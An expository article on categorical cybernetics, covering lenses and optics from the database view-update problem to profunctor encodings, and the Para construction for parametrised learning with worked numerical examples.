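# Lenses, optics and categorical cybernetics as a theory of feedback and learning

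## Background: feedback systems, categories and the diagrams used to compose them

Categorical cybernetics is a research programme in applied category theory, the field that applies category theory, an abstract mathematics of composition, to engineering and the sciences. It studies systems that act, receive a signal about the result, and adjust. The programme took its name in 2019, and much of its early work came from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Its members claim that controllers, learning algorithms and the players of games share one mathematical form.

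A thermostat is a familiar feedback system. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with a set point, such as 20 degrees, and switches the heating on or off. The room then warms or cools, which changes the next reading.

A neural network in training does something similar with numbers. It computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest possible network has a single weight p that multiplies the input. If p is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer was 9 and the training procedure scores an error as half its square, the slope of that score with respect to p is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, p becomes 2.9 and the same input gives 8.7.

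Two shops set their prices every morning. One owner charges 10, counts the day's profit, works out that 9 would have earned more given the other shop's price, and charges 9 the next day. Economists would call this a repeated game. The prices stop changing, if they ever do, when neither owner could earn more by changing only their own price.

Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, propose a common framework for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and a "controller". The three examples fit it roughly as follows.

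| Process | What runs forwards | What comes back | Adjustable setting | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | heat, giving a temperature | gap between reading and set point | heater on or off | thermostat |
| Neural network | input, giving an output | slope of the error | weights | gradient descent |
| Shop in a price game | price, giving sales | profit | pricing rule | owner |

Researchers in the programme call the common form a parametrised optic, which is a process with a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter that something else sets. The 2021 paper works through networks and games but not thermostats. Jules Hedges, a mathematician at Strathclyde, argues more loosely for the wider resemblance in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, where he counts learning and strategic analysis as aspects of control theory "with a certain amount of squinting".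 Making the resemblance exact requires some vocabulary.

### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects, arrows (or morphisms) from one object to another, and a rule for composing arrows that meet end to end. Every object must have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. Grouping must also make no difference, so (f then g) then h is the same arrow as f then (g then h). Fong and Spivak (2018) give these requirements in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, a textbook of applied category theory.

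Sets and functions form the standard example of a category. In a thermostat, a sensor turns temperatures into voltages and a switch turns voltages into "on" or "off". Composing them gives a function from temperatures to "on" or "off", which might send 18 degrees to "on". They can't be composed in the reverse order, because the switch outputs "on" or "off" and the sensor needs a temperature. The objects of the category, which here are sets, determine which functions can be composed.

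Arrows need not be functions. For example, any ordering gives a category with an arrow from A to B whenever A is less than or equal to B.

A functor is a translation from one category to another. It sends objects to objects, arrows to arrows and identities to identities. It also respects composition, so translating "f then g" gives the same arrow as translating f and g separately and composing the results. Assigning meanings to computer programs works in the same way. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) opens with the example of a toy programming language. In such a language, one program might set x to 5 and another might set y to x + 1. The meaning of each program is the change it makes to the computer's memory. Running the first and then the second gives a longer program whose meaning is the first change followed by the second, which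 leaves x at 5 and y at 6. The meaning of the longer program can therefore be worked out from the meanings of the two short ones.

### Side by side: monoidal categories and string diagrams

A monoidal category adds an operation, written ⊗, for placing systems and their interfaces side by side. If f₁ goes from X₁ to Y₁ and f₂ goes from X₂ to Y₂, then f₁ ⊗ f₂ goes from X₁ ⊗ X₂ to Y₁ ⊗ Y₂. For example, two thermostats in separate flats together send the pair of temperatures (18, 22) to the pair (on, off). A monoidal category also has a unit object, usually written I, which represents an empty interface, so placing it beside another interface adds nothing.

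The two ways of combining arrows have to agree. Composing f₁ with g₁, composing f₂ with g₂, and then setting the results side by side must give the same arrow as setting f₁ beside f₂, setting g₁ beside g₂, and composing those. Such equations soon become tedious to write in symbols, but in a string diagram both sides are the same picture. Each arrow is a box and each object is a wire. Composed arrows are drawn in a row, and arrows set side by side are drawn one above another. A box with no wires on its right is an arrow into I.

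Mac Lane's coherence theorem justifies reasoning with the diagrams, and *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) invokes it for this purpose. If one diagram deforms continuously into another, both represent the same arrow, and every equation that the monoidal laws require corresponds to such a deformation.

String diagrams can also show information that a formula leaves out. Piedeleu and Zanasi consider a resource-intensive computation g whose result another process f needs twice. The expression f(g(x), g(x)) doesn't specify whether g runs twice or runs once and has its result copied. In the string diagram for the first case, the wire for x splits and feeds two copies of g. In the diagram for the second, x feeds a single g, and the output wire splits.

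Engineers had long drawn circuits and signal flow graphs. According to Piedeleu and Zanasi, there was no theory of how to cut these drawings into pieces and put the pieces together, so people tended to analyse each drawing as a whole. A string diagram is both a drawing and a piece of syntax, and a functor can give it a meaning in the same way that one gives meaning to a program.

*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) builds diagrams that carry, besides their wiring, a quantity that drives the motion, which is potential energy in mechanics and the error score in learning. Two functors each turn such a diagram into a step-by-step update rule. One stores positions and momenta, and the other stores only positions. When the same diagram of particles joined by springs is used for both, the functor with momentum yields a discrete wave equation, and the functor without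 it yields a discrete heat equation, in which differences even out. Applied to a neural network, the functor without momentum yields gradient descent. A diagram may therefore fix how a system is connected but not how it moves, which also depends on the choice of what is stored between steps.

### What "compositional" means

A description is compositional when one can compute the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts and the way they are wired together. Libkind and Myers (2025) build a general systems theory around this idea in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. Each system interacts with its surroundings only through an interface, a pattern of connections joins these interfaces, and a "compositionality theorem" lets one derive facts about the joined system from facts about its components. They add that such a theorem is not always available. Often the behaviours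 of the parts give only some of the behaviours of the whole, and the researcher has to study the ones they leave out.

Fong and Spivak show how easily it fails. In their example, a "system" records which of three people, a, b and c, are in contact, directly or through others. In one system a and b are in contact and c is alone. In another b and c are in contact and a is alone. Joining the systems pools the contacts, so all three people end up in contact. If we ask only whether a is in contact with c, the answer is no for each system separately but yes for the two joined. A health official who collects only the two separate answers from two local authorities will miss the route of infection, however the answers are combined, because they leave out b's contacts.

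The official's question is a functor. If we order the systems by the contacts they include, adding contacts never turns a yes into a no, so the question preserves the arrows of that ordering. But it does not preserve joining, so we learn little from finding a functor until we know which operation it preserves.

Hedges has contrasted compositional systems with emergent ones, whose collective behaviour is hard to trace to the parts. According to the summary in Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), he regards compositionality as "extremely delicate" and worth going to extreme lengths to secure. Feedback loops make it difficult to achieve. People usually want a yes-or-no answer about a loop, such as whether it settles down, but two devices that each settle on their own can oscillate forever when connected.

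### Cybernetics, and categorical cybernetics

The word "cybernetics" comes from a Greek verb for steering or governing. Norbert Wiener founded the modern subject by describing both machines and living things in terms of information and feedback. *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks* (2026) recounts that H. S. Tsien carried the theory into engineering, and that W. Ross Ashby contributed the theory of black boxes and the law of requisite variety (roughly, that a controller's responses must be as varied as the disturbances it must counter). In the seminar *Games with players*, the category theorist Matteo Capucci (2021) borrowed Kolmogorov's definition of cybernetics as the science of systems that take in, store and process information in order to control something.

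Hedges defines cybernetics more briefly as "the control theory of complex systems". In the CyberCat Institute post, he writes that cybernetics went through a cycle of hype in the 1960s and 1970s, its advocates claimed too much, and the field fell apart. He wants to revive the word because the old movement crossed disciplines freely and because the word is "just too cool to not use".

According to Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023), Hedges coined the term "categorical cybernetics" in 2019, after several years' work on compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones. Hedges moved to Glasgow the next year, when Capucci started a doctorate there. Bruno Gavranović was already in the same group, working on a categorical treatment of machine learning. Games and neural networks, the two examples the theory handles best, were thus already specialities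 of people who came to work in the same department.

At first, not everyone used the name in the same way. Toby St Clere Smithe came to the subject from theoretical neuroscience. In a conference talk, *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, Smithe (2020) offered a rule of thumb: "If it perceives and acts, then it is a cybernetic system". The paper of the same title that followed (Smithe, 2021) gave a formal definition, which requires a dynamical system to realise a generalised game, and connected the two-way circuits of the cortex with the way Bayesian updates compose.

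The paper by Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel appeared later in 2021 and put parametrised optics at the centre. In the abstract of a talk, *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (Bayes Centre, 2023), Hedges uses "categorical cybernetics" for both a general theory of optics and its examples: the derivatives that train neural networks, Bayesian inference, payoffs in games, values in control and reinforcement learning, and updates to data and to state machines. This leaves out much that Wiener or Ashby would have called cybernetics. In the narrower sense, categorical cybernetics is the study of controlled two-way processes using parametrised optics.

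### Three questions about the programme

The description raises three questions: whether it is correct, whether it yields anything new, and whether it explains what it is for a system to pursue a goal. A good answer to one does not answer the others.

Capucci and colleagues acknowledge in the founding paper that their construction lacks "a feedback mechanism, central in cybernetics". A parametrised optic describes a single round, in which a parameter goes in and a response comes out, and nothing connects that response to the next round's parameter. They add gradient descent to make this connection for neural networks, but for games they include no updating and go straight to the equilibrium, the point at which every player is content. According to a later post from the CyberCat Institute, almost every application beyond game theory needs iteration, which researchers had been handling "only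 semi-formally for some time". Thermostats are therefore harder to model this way than they look, because all they do is iterate.

After listing the processes that optics describe, Hedges asks "so what?" and how anyone might use this knowledge to solve actual problems. Redescribing a network's training does not make it faster. Diagrammatic languages can still have practical uses, however. Piedeleu and Zanasi point to the ZX-calculus, a string-diagram language for quantum computing that now underlies state-of-the-art algorithms for simplifying quantum circuits and is used in industry. A comparable success for optics would be a theorem, an algorithm or a piece of software that specialists in learning, games or control did not already have.

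In a footnote, the 2021 paper treats agency as a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. The mathematics supports this view, since every parametrised arrow is an ordinary arrow with its inputs arranged differently. One can draw the heater's switch as a parameter and the thermostat as the agent that sets it, or draw thermostat, heater and room as a single box with no agent, and the room's temperature will be the same. Capucci (2022), in *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, distinguishes what a cybernetic system is made of from what it can be seen to do, and asks when two such systems are interchangeable to an observer. By that test the two drawings may well be interchangeable, and a theory of goal-directedness would have to give some reason for preferring the one with an agent.

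## Lenses and optics: processes that run forwards and then back

The lens, from which the programme builds everything else, grew out of a problem with databases. For example, a shop keeps a table of its products with their costs, sale prices and profits. Its buyer works with a view, a stored query that shows only the products and their costs. When the buyer edits a cost in the view, the table must change so that the query returns the edited figure. The view-update problem is how to choose that change, and it is hard because several changes to the table may produce the same view.

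### Editing a view

*Update Semantics of Relational Views* (Bancilhon and Spyratos, 1981) gives an example of the difficulty. The buyer cuts every cost by 10 per cent. Suppose the only product costs 100 and sells for 150.

| What stays fixed | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the edit) | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Sale price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 67% |
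| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 56% |
| Profit as a share of cost | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

In each of the last three rows the view shows 90, as the buyer wanted. According to *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022), Bancilhon and Spyratos began from the intuition that an edit should leave alone anything the view does not show. That is impossible here because profit is price minus cost, so changing the cost also changes the price or the profit. Someone must decide which of the hidden columns to hold fixed.

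Bancilhon and Spyratos call the thing held fixed a complement of the view, meaning a second view that, together with the first, determines the whole database. The sale price, the profit and the profit rate are each complements of the cost. Once we fix a complement, an edit has at most one translation, which is the database state with the new view and the old complement. They prove that a view has a unique smallest complement only if it shows everything or nothing. For every other view, they treat the choice of complement as a matter of policy.

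The policy also affects which edits are possible. In the example, a product may never sell below cost. The buyer cannot raise the cost to 160 if the policy keeps the sale price at 150, but can if it keeps the profit at 50, because the price then rises to 210.

Their main theorem is that any consistent way of translating a set of edits holds some complement constant, provided users can perform the edits one after another and can always undo them. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, replied that other reasonable translations are possible if users don't have to be able to undo every edit.

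### Get, put and the three laws

Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, took up the problem as designers of programming languages. They were building Harmony, a system for synchronising data such as the bookmark files of different web browsers, and they needed to convert each file format to a common one and back. They called such a two-way conversion a lens. It consists of two functions, where X is the set of possible sources and Y the set of possible views:

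get : X → Y

put : X × Y → X

The function get extracts the view, and the function put takes the old source and an edited view and returns a new source. In their example, the source is an address book with a phone number and a web address for each person, and the view shows only the phone numbers. Someone changes Pat's number in the view, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The put function then updates Pat's number in the source, keeps Pat's web address, removes Chris, and adds Jo with a default web address, since the old source has none for Jo.

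Three laws describe how the two functions should fit together:

- GetPut: put(x, get(x)) = x. Putting back an unedited view changes nothing.
- PutGet: get(put(x, y)) = y. After an edit, the view shows exactly what the user entered.
- PutPut: put(put(x, y₁), y₂) = put(x, y₂). A second edit completely overwrites the first.

In the shop, let a source be a pair (cost, price) and let get return the cost. The policy that preserves profit has put((100, 150), 90) = (90, 140). Cutting the cost again to 80 gives (80, 130), the same result as going from 100 to 80 in one step, as PutPut requires. The policy that preserves the sale price also satisfies all three laws wherever it is defined. The laws therefore exclude some bad translations but don't determine which reasonable one to use.

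Foster and colleagues describe a bad translation in which the source is a text and a number, and the view shows only the text. If put always resets the number to 0, putting back an unedited text can change the source, which breaks GetPut. A more useful put treats the number as a version counter and adds 1 whenever the text changes. Starting from version 7, two successive edits give version 9, but going straight to the final text gives version 8. This breaks PutPut, although a version counter ought to behave this way. Foster and colleagues made PutPut optional because several of their own tools for handling trees also break it.

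They also related their definitions to the earlier database theory. Up to some technical conditions, the lenses that obey all three laws are exactly the translations that hold a complement constant. Those that obey GetPut and PutGet match a looser class, which other database researchers had called dynamic views.

A programmer who writes get and put separately has to prove that they fit together. Foster and colleagues avoided this with a small language in which every expression defines both functions at once. The address-book lens, for example, takes a single line. The language's combinators build large lenses from small ones and preserve the first two laws. The language is compositional in the sense of the previous section, except that checking the parts of a recursive lens was not enough to establish that put works on every possible edit. For that, Foster and colleagues had to reason about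 the whole program.

### When the feedback is not an edited copy

So far the thing that comes back has been a new version of the thing that went out. Programmers soon wanted more freedom. If we replace the first entry of the pair (3, 5) with a word, the result is ("three", 5), which is no longer a pair of numbers. A polymorphic lens allows for this by giving each interface two sets, one for what travels forwards and one for what travels back. A lens from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) consists of

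get : X → Y

put : X × Y′ → X′

An input x arrives and the lens emits y = get(x). The environment, which is whatever lies to the right of the lens, returns some y′. The put function then combines y′ with the original x to produce x′, which leaves on the left.

Suppose a second lens goes from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′). The composite of the two has

get(x) = get₂(get₁(x))

put(x, z′) = put₁(x, put₂(get₁(x), z′))

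The second formula looks awkward because put₂ needs a y, and the only way to obtain one is to apply get₁ to x again.

Suppose two composed lenses each square their input on the way forwards and multiply the feedback by twice their input on the way back, so that get(x) = x² and put(x, y′) = 2x · y′ for both. An input of 3 becomes 9 and then 81. If the feedback from the environment is 1, the second lens returns 2 × 9 × 1 = 18, and the first returns 2 × 3 × 18 = 108. This is the slope of x⁴ at 3. The composition formula here is the chain rule, which is why backpropagation fits this form.

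These lenses break the laws. GetPut would require put₁(3, 9) to be 3, but it is 54. The lenses still work as intended, because 54 measures how sensitive some later quantity is to x and is not meant as a new value for x. Similarly, *Categories of Optics* (Riley, 2018) explains that compositional game theory uses get to turn what a player observes into a move, and put to compute the utility of the moves that the players choose. That utility is not an updated version of what the player observed. If X′ and X are different sets, PutGet cannot be written down, since get accepts elements of X and put returns elements of X′.

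Learning and games therefore use lenses without the laws, which widens the range of examples but removes the guarantee that a lens's two halves fit together. Any two functions with matching inputs and outputs now form a lens, even if put always returns 0. The definition restricts only which information is available at each stage.

### Optics: choosing what to store

A lens keeps the whole of x until the feedback arrives. This is often more than it needs, and in some settings it is impossible, because not every category has a way of copying x so that one copy can go forwards while the other waits. An optic drops the requirement. Whoever defines the optic chooses an object M, called the residual, to hold whatever the backward pass will need. An optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) then consists of a triple (M, f, b), with

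f : X → M ⊗ Y (the forward pass)

b : M ⊗ Y′ → X′ (the backward pass)

The forward pass produces an output for the environment and something to store. The backward pass combines what was stored with the environment's response. The definition uses the operation ⊗, which places things side by side, but doesn't require copying, so it makes sense in any monoidal category.

The squaring lens can be written as an optic in more than one way. One version stores the input. Given 3, it outputs 9, stores 3, and later multiplies the feedback by twice the stored number. Another version doubles the input before storing it, so it outputs 9, stores 6, and later multiplies the feedback by the stored number. Both versions turn feedback of 18 into 108. The theory counts them as the same optic because they always give the same outputs for the same inputs and feedback.

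The general rule lets us move work on the residual from one pass to the other. Suppose r is an arrow from M to N (doubling, in the example). We can apply r at the end of the forward pass and store the result in N, or store the original in M and apply r at the start of the backward pass. The two triples represent the same optic. An optic is an equivalence class of triples, where two triples are equivalent if a chain of such moves connects them. Riley compares the residual to scratch space that nobody outside can inspect.

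Category theorists write the set of all optics from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) as

∫ᴹ C(X, M ⊗ Y) × C(M ⊗ Y′, X′)

Here C(X, M ⊗ Y) is the set of arrows from X to M ⊗ Y in the category C. The integral sign with its variable at the top denotes a coend, which collects the pairs of forward and backward arrows for every M and then identifies pairs that differ only by a move of the kind just described.

Optics are easier to compose than lenses. If the first optic has residual M and the second has residual N, the composite has residual M ⊗ N. On the way forwards, the first optic stores information in M and passes its output to the second, which stores information in N. On the way back, the second uses what is in N and passes its result to the first, which uses what is in M. In a string diagram, an optic has a hole in the middle for the environment, and composing two optics means placing one in the hole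 of the other.

### How optics reduce to lenses

If the category allows copying and discarding, as sets and functions do, optics turn out to be lenses again. Riley proves this in two steps. We start from the formula above, with ordinary pairing × in place of ⊗:

∫ᴹ C(X, M × Y) × C(M × Y′, X′)

≅ ∫ᴹ C(X, M) × C(X, Y) × C(M × Y′, X′)

≅ C(X, Y) × C(X × Y′, X′)

The symbol ≅ means that the elements of the two sets correspond one to one. A function returning a pair is the same as two functions, one for each member of the pair, so in the first step we split the forward pass into a function that computes the stored part and another that computes the output. In the second step, we move the function that computes the stored part into the backward pass. The residual is now x itself, and M has disappeared. This leaves a function from X to Y and a function from X × Y′ to X′, which are get and put.

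The procedure changes the version that stores 6 into one that stores 3 and does the doubling in the backward pass. Conversely, any lens becomes an optic that copies its input, stores one copy, and applies *get* to the other.

The first step fails when the forward pass is random. Suppose a process tosses a coin, shows the result to the environment and stores the same result. The output and the stored result are each heads half the time, but describing them separately leaves out the fact that they always agree. A lens would have to toss the coin again on the way back and might get a different result. An optic avoids this by keeping the first result in its residual. Riley noted in 2018 that researchers wanted a probabilistic version of compositional game theory and that the right replacement for the lens was not yet clear.

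The residual also clarifies the older theory of databases. When the policy that preserves profit is written as an optic, its forward pass can split (100, 150) into a stored profit of 50 and a visible cost of 100. When the buyer enters 90, the backward pass adds the stored 50 and returns (90, 140). The residual here is the complement that Bancilhon and Spyratos would hold constant. Riley shows that, under mild conditions, every lens obeying the three laws can be represented this way, with forward and backward passes that are inverses of each other. For lenses that break the laws, such as those in learning and games, the residual is only what the backward pass needs.

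### Branching, and passes in different categories

Changing ⊗ changes the kind of process the definition describes. Suppose we replace "both M and Y" with "either M or Y", written M ⊔ Y. The forward pass now either produces an output for the environment or sets something aside and produces no output at all. The resulting optic is called a prism. A calculation like the one above, with the roles of the two passes swapped, reduces it to two functions:

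match : X → X′ ⊔ Y

build : Y′ → X′

If the input has the right form, match extracts a y, the environment responds with a y′, and build makes the final result from y′ alone. Otherwise match returns a final result without involving the environment.

*Profunctor optics, a categorical update* (Clarke, Elkins and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that composes a prism, which recognises text as a postal address, with a lens, which picks out the street. The composite extracts "221b Baker St" from "221b Baker St, London, UK". Replacing the street with "4 Marylebone Rd" gives "4 Marylebone Rd, London, UK". If the text is not an address, the composite extracts nothing.

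Programmers call that composite an affine traversal. It isn't a lens, because it may fail to find its target, or a prism, because it must keep the rest of the address when it does find one. It is another optic, whose residual can hold either a final answer or some surrounding context. Riley treats all these variants together by letting a category of residuals act on another category, where an action is a rule for combining a residual M with an object Y. Combining them as a pair gives lenses, and combining them as alternatives gives prisms. Other actions give optics for visiting every item in a list or for applying a function throughout a data structure. The same proof shows that optics compose properly for every choice of action.

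In all of these, both passes live in the same category. A mixed optic removes this restriction. Its forward pass is an arrow in a category C and its backward pass an arrow in another category D, and a residual can combine with the objects of both. In symbols, with · for the first action and • for the second, the set of mixed optics is

∫ᴹ C(X, M · Y) × D(M • Y′, X′)

In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a box holds the number 42. A program changes its contents to "hello" and then to "world", and each change adds a line to a log. Reading the box is an ordinary function, but updating it is a function with a side effect, so it belongs to a different category. Using different categories for the forward and backward directions also allows a random forward pass to be paired with a backward pass that returns expected values, as in work on reinforcement learning.

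Programmers had invented several lenses with side effects or other complications, each with its own rule of composition, and in general the rules were incompatible. Clarke and colleagues show that many of these lenses are mixed optics, and use the definition to find kinds that nobody had described. One modest example is the classifying lens, whose update function takes a whole list of known examples instead of a single source. Given a list of irises with their species and measurements, plus the measurements of a new flower, it can return a complete record for the new flower with a species filled in. Riley points out that it is less clear what should replace the three laws when the two passes are in different categories.

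### The programmers' encoding

Programming libraries rarely store an optic as a triple. *Profunctor Optics* (Pickering, Gibbons and Wu, 2017) explains that a getter and a setter for one field are easy to write, but reaching a field inside a field inside a list usually takes a separate statement for each level. Composing a lens with a prism is harder, because they consist of different functions and each combination of kinds of optic would need its own formula. The paper therefore represents every optic as a single function.

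The encoding depends on profunctors. A profunctor P assigns to each pair of types (A, B) a collection P(A, B), whose elements we can think of as devices that accept an A and yield a B. We must be able to attach one function before such a device to prepare its input and another after it to process its output. In the simplest example, P(A, B) is the set of functions from A to B.

For lenses we need one more operation, which turns a device in P(A, B) into a device in P(M × A, M × B) that leaves the M component unchanged. A profunctor with such an operation, subject to a few equations, is called a Tambara module. For prisms we need the corresponding operation from P(A, B) to P(M ⊔ A, M ⊔ B).

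Now take an optic (M, f, b) from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′), and any device in P(Y, Y′). First extend the device so that it lets M pass through. Then attach f in front and b behind. The result is a device in P(X, X′). An optic therefore gives a function

P(Y, Y′) → P(X, X′)

that works in the same way for every suitable P.

With the squaring lens, let the device be an ordinary function that doubles its input, standing in for the environment. Given 3, the lens passes 9 to the device, which returns 18, and the lens then uses 3 and 18 to produce 108. Wrapping the lens around its environment therefore gives a function from numbers to numbers that sends 3 to 108.

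Optics in this form compose like ordinary functions. A second optic, from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′), turns devices in P(Z, Z′) into devices in P(Y, Y′), and the first turns those into devices in P(X, X′). We compose the optics by applying one after the other, without the awkward formula for put. A lens works for every P that can handle pairs, and a prism for every P that can handle alternatives. Their composite works for every P that can handle both, so the programmer needs no special rule for combining them. In Haskell, the optic for the street in an address is written "address.street", where the dot is the usual symbol for composing functions.

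By the representation theorem, every function of the above form that acts uniformly on all suitable P comes from exactly one optic. The idea of the proof is to pick a particular P for which the elements of P(X, X′) are the optics from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′). The identity optic is then an element of P(Y, Y′), and applying the function to it gives an optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′). This is the required optic, because uniformity ensures that the function's value at the identity determines all its other values.

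Pickering and colleagues proved the equivalence for the familiar kinds of data accessor. Riley proved it for any action, and credited earlier independent proofs to Milewski and to Boisseau and Gibbons. Clarke and colleagues extended the theorem to mixed optics. Much of the underlying mathematics is older. Pastro and Street defined the category of optics in 2008, under another name, while studying Tambara modules for reasons unrelated to programming.

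Riley reports that a library for the PureScript language uses the profunctor encoding directly, whereas most optics in Haskell's widely used lens library use a close relative of it, for efficiency and compatibility with older code. The success of these libraries is evidence that optics are a good way to handle data, but it is not evidence about controllers or learners, whose feedback obeys none of the laws that programmers rely on.

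### Feedback that depends on the output

A ticket machine may display a price or a notice that the show has sold out. The customer can pay or decline if shown a price, but can only walk away if shown the notice. An ordinary lens has a single set Y′ of possible responses for both displays, so it would need a rule for what happens when a customer pays for a ticket that the machine hasn't offered.

A dependent lens has a set of responses Y′(y) for each output y and a set of feedback values X′(x) for each input x. Its get function is still a function from X to Y. For each input x, its put function takes a response in Y′(get(x)) and returns an element of X′(x). Many interactive systems have this form. In a game, for example, the moves available to an opponent depend on the move just played.

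Work on databases also leads to something similar. For sets and functions, the three lens laws together force the source to split into the view and a complement, which is too strict for many applications. Riley describes a proposed remedy, the c-lens, in which put accepts only permitted changes from the current view, not any new view. If the view is a counter that can only go up, a user may move from 5 to 7 but not to 3. The permitted changes are the arrows of a category. Riley conjectured that c-lenses are the lawful optics for some action, but could not identify the action.

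Combining dependence with residuals is harder, because the definition of an optic pairs M with a fixed set Y′. If the responses vary with the output, the stored information has to vary too. Gavranović (2022), in *Space-time tradeoffs of lenses and optics via higher category theory*, points to four separate works that try to bring the many two-way constructions under one definition. *Compound Optics* (2022) generalises optics to bicategories, which have arrows between arrows, but leaves open how to extend the profunctor encoding, which programmers find convenient, to that setting.

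### Equal optics with unequal costs

Suppose we compose two squaring lenses and give the composite the input 3. The lens formula keeps only this original input, so on the way back it must square 3 again to get the intermediate value 9, which the second lens needs. If we turn each lens into an optic before composing, the residual holds both 3 and 9, and nothing has to be recomputed. This takes less time but uses more memory.

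The difference grows quickly with longer chains. Three composed lenses evaluate get functions six times, three going forwards and three going back. A chain of 100 would need 5,050 evaluations, whereas 100 composed optics would need 100 but would have to store 100 values. Gavranović identifies the lens method with gradient checkpointing, a technique for training very large neural networks when there isn't enough memory for all the intermediate results. Conal Elliott encountered the same repeated work in 2018 while trying to compute derivatives efficiently. Elliott's remedy was to have the forward pass return both its output and a function that later takes the feedback as input.

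Optics as defined above cannot express this difference. The arrow that sends x to (x, x²) turns one residual into the other, so the two composites count as the same optic. Gavranović accepts this for someone who observes an optic from outside, but objects that programmers choose an optic's internal workings, and that choice may determine whether a computation finishes.

He therefore proposes a finer structure, the 2-category of optics, in which triples with different residuals stay distinct. The arrow r no longer makes two triples equal but goes from one to the other, and he reads it as "can be optimised to". Treating triples joined by these arrows as equal gives back the ordinary category of optics. In the finer setting, the translation from lenses to optics is no longer quite a functor. Translating a composite lens gives the version that recomputes, while composing the translations gives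 the version that stores, and an arrow leads from the first to the second. Gavranović conjectures, but has not proved, that the usual equivalence between lenses and optics comes from a relationship between richer structures.

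## The Para construction: adding parameters that something else controls

The squaring lens always squares its input, whatever feedback it receives, but a learner has to be able to change. The one-weight network from the first section multiplies its input by p, and a training step moves p from 2 to 2.9. As lenses, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 2.9" are separate and fixed. Neither lets an optimiser send in a new weight or receive a slope for the old one. The residual doesn't help, because the forward pass fills it and nothing outside the lens can access it.

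Treating the weight as part of the input, so that the lens takes a pair (p, x), works for one layer but makes layers hard to compose. If the next layer also takes a pair, the first layer's output, a single number, doesn't fit it. The first layer would have to pass the next layer's weight through as well, and in a deep network, the weights of every later layer.

Capucci and Myers (2024), in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, attribute the problem to the different roles of inputs and parameters. The user of a trained model supplies its input, while something else, such as gradient descent, supplies its parameters. Composition should therefore pass each model's output to the next as input and leave all the parameters open.

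### Parametrised morphisms

The Para construction builds this rule into a category. Given a monoidal category C, Para(C) has the same objects as C. A morphism from X to Y is a pair (P, f), where P is an object, the parameter, and f is an arrow of C:

f : P ⊗ X → Y

Each morphism may have a different P. If (Q, g) is a morphism from Y to Z, the composite has parameter Q ⊗ P, and for functions it is

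(q, p, x) ↦ g(q, f(p, x))

The output of f goes into g, and both parameters stay open. A morphism whose parameter is the empty interface I is an ordinary arrow of C. Capucci and colleagues draw parameters as vertical wires in string diagrams, so joining boxes from left to right leaves the parameter wires free.

The parameter can come from a different category than X and Y if, as with residuals, an action combines the two kinds of object. Capucci and colleagues also use the mirror-image construction, which puts the extra object on the output side, as in X → M ⊗ Y. An optic's forward pass has this form, and its backward pass is a parametrised morphism with the same M. An optic therefore already contains a parameter, but its own forward pass sets it.

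According to Capucci and Myers, Hermida and Tennent first described this way of composing in 2012. Applied category theorists took it up only after Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras called it Para and used it in their work on backpropagation.

### Two affine layers

An affine layer with one input and one output multiplies its input x by a weight w and adds a bias b. It computes wx + b, and its parameter is the pair (w, b). If a layer with weight 2 and bias 1 feeds into a second layer with weight 3 and bias −1, an input of 3 becomes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and then 3 × 7 − 1 = 20.

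The composite in Para has four adjustable numbers:

(w₂, b₂, w₁, b₁, x) ↦ w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂

Larger layers work the same way, with a matrix of weights and a list of biases. A layer from 784 pixels to 128 intermediate values has 100,480 parameters, and one from those 128 values to 10 scores has 1,290. Their composite has 101,770 parameters, and the order of the factors in the product of the two parameter spaces shows which layer each parameter belongs to.

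Multiplying out the small example gives w₂w₁x + (w₂b₁ + b₂), which is again an affine function of x. At the values above it is 6x + 2, so a single layer with weight 6 and bias 2 would give the same outputs. Para still treats the pair of layers and the single layer as different morphisms, because one has four adjustable numbers and the other has two. (Real networks put a fixed nonlinear function between layers so that they don't collapse like this. That function is a morphism with parameter I.)

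### Reparametrisation and weight tying

A reparametrisation changes how the parameter is supplied. Given a morphism (P, f) and an arrow r from P′ to P, we obtain a new morphism with parameter P′, which computes f(r(p′), x). For example, the function

r(w₂, b₂, w₁, b₁) = (w₂w₁, w₂b₁ + b₂)

turns the single affine layer into the two-layer composite. Fixing a weight at 2 is also a reparametrisation, along the function from a one-element set that picks out 2.

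Weight tying makes several components use the same parameter. In Para, it is reparametrisation along the copying function, which sends (w, b) to (w, b, w, b). If both affine layers have weight 2 and bias 1, an input of 3 becomes 7 and then 15. With separate weights, the slope of the output would be 7 with respect to the second weight, which multiplies 7, and 6 with respect to the first, which multiplies 3 and whose effect the second layer doubles. Updating the weights separately would therefore make them unequal.

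With tied weights, a small change ε in w changes both copies by ε, so the output changes by about 7ε + 6ε, and the slope with respect to the shared weight is 13. Differentiating the tied function w(wx + b) + b directly gives the same result, 2wx + b = 13. When the forward pass copies a weight, the backward pass therefore adds the slopes from the copies.

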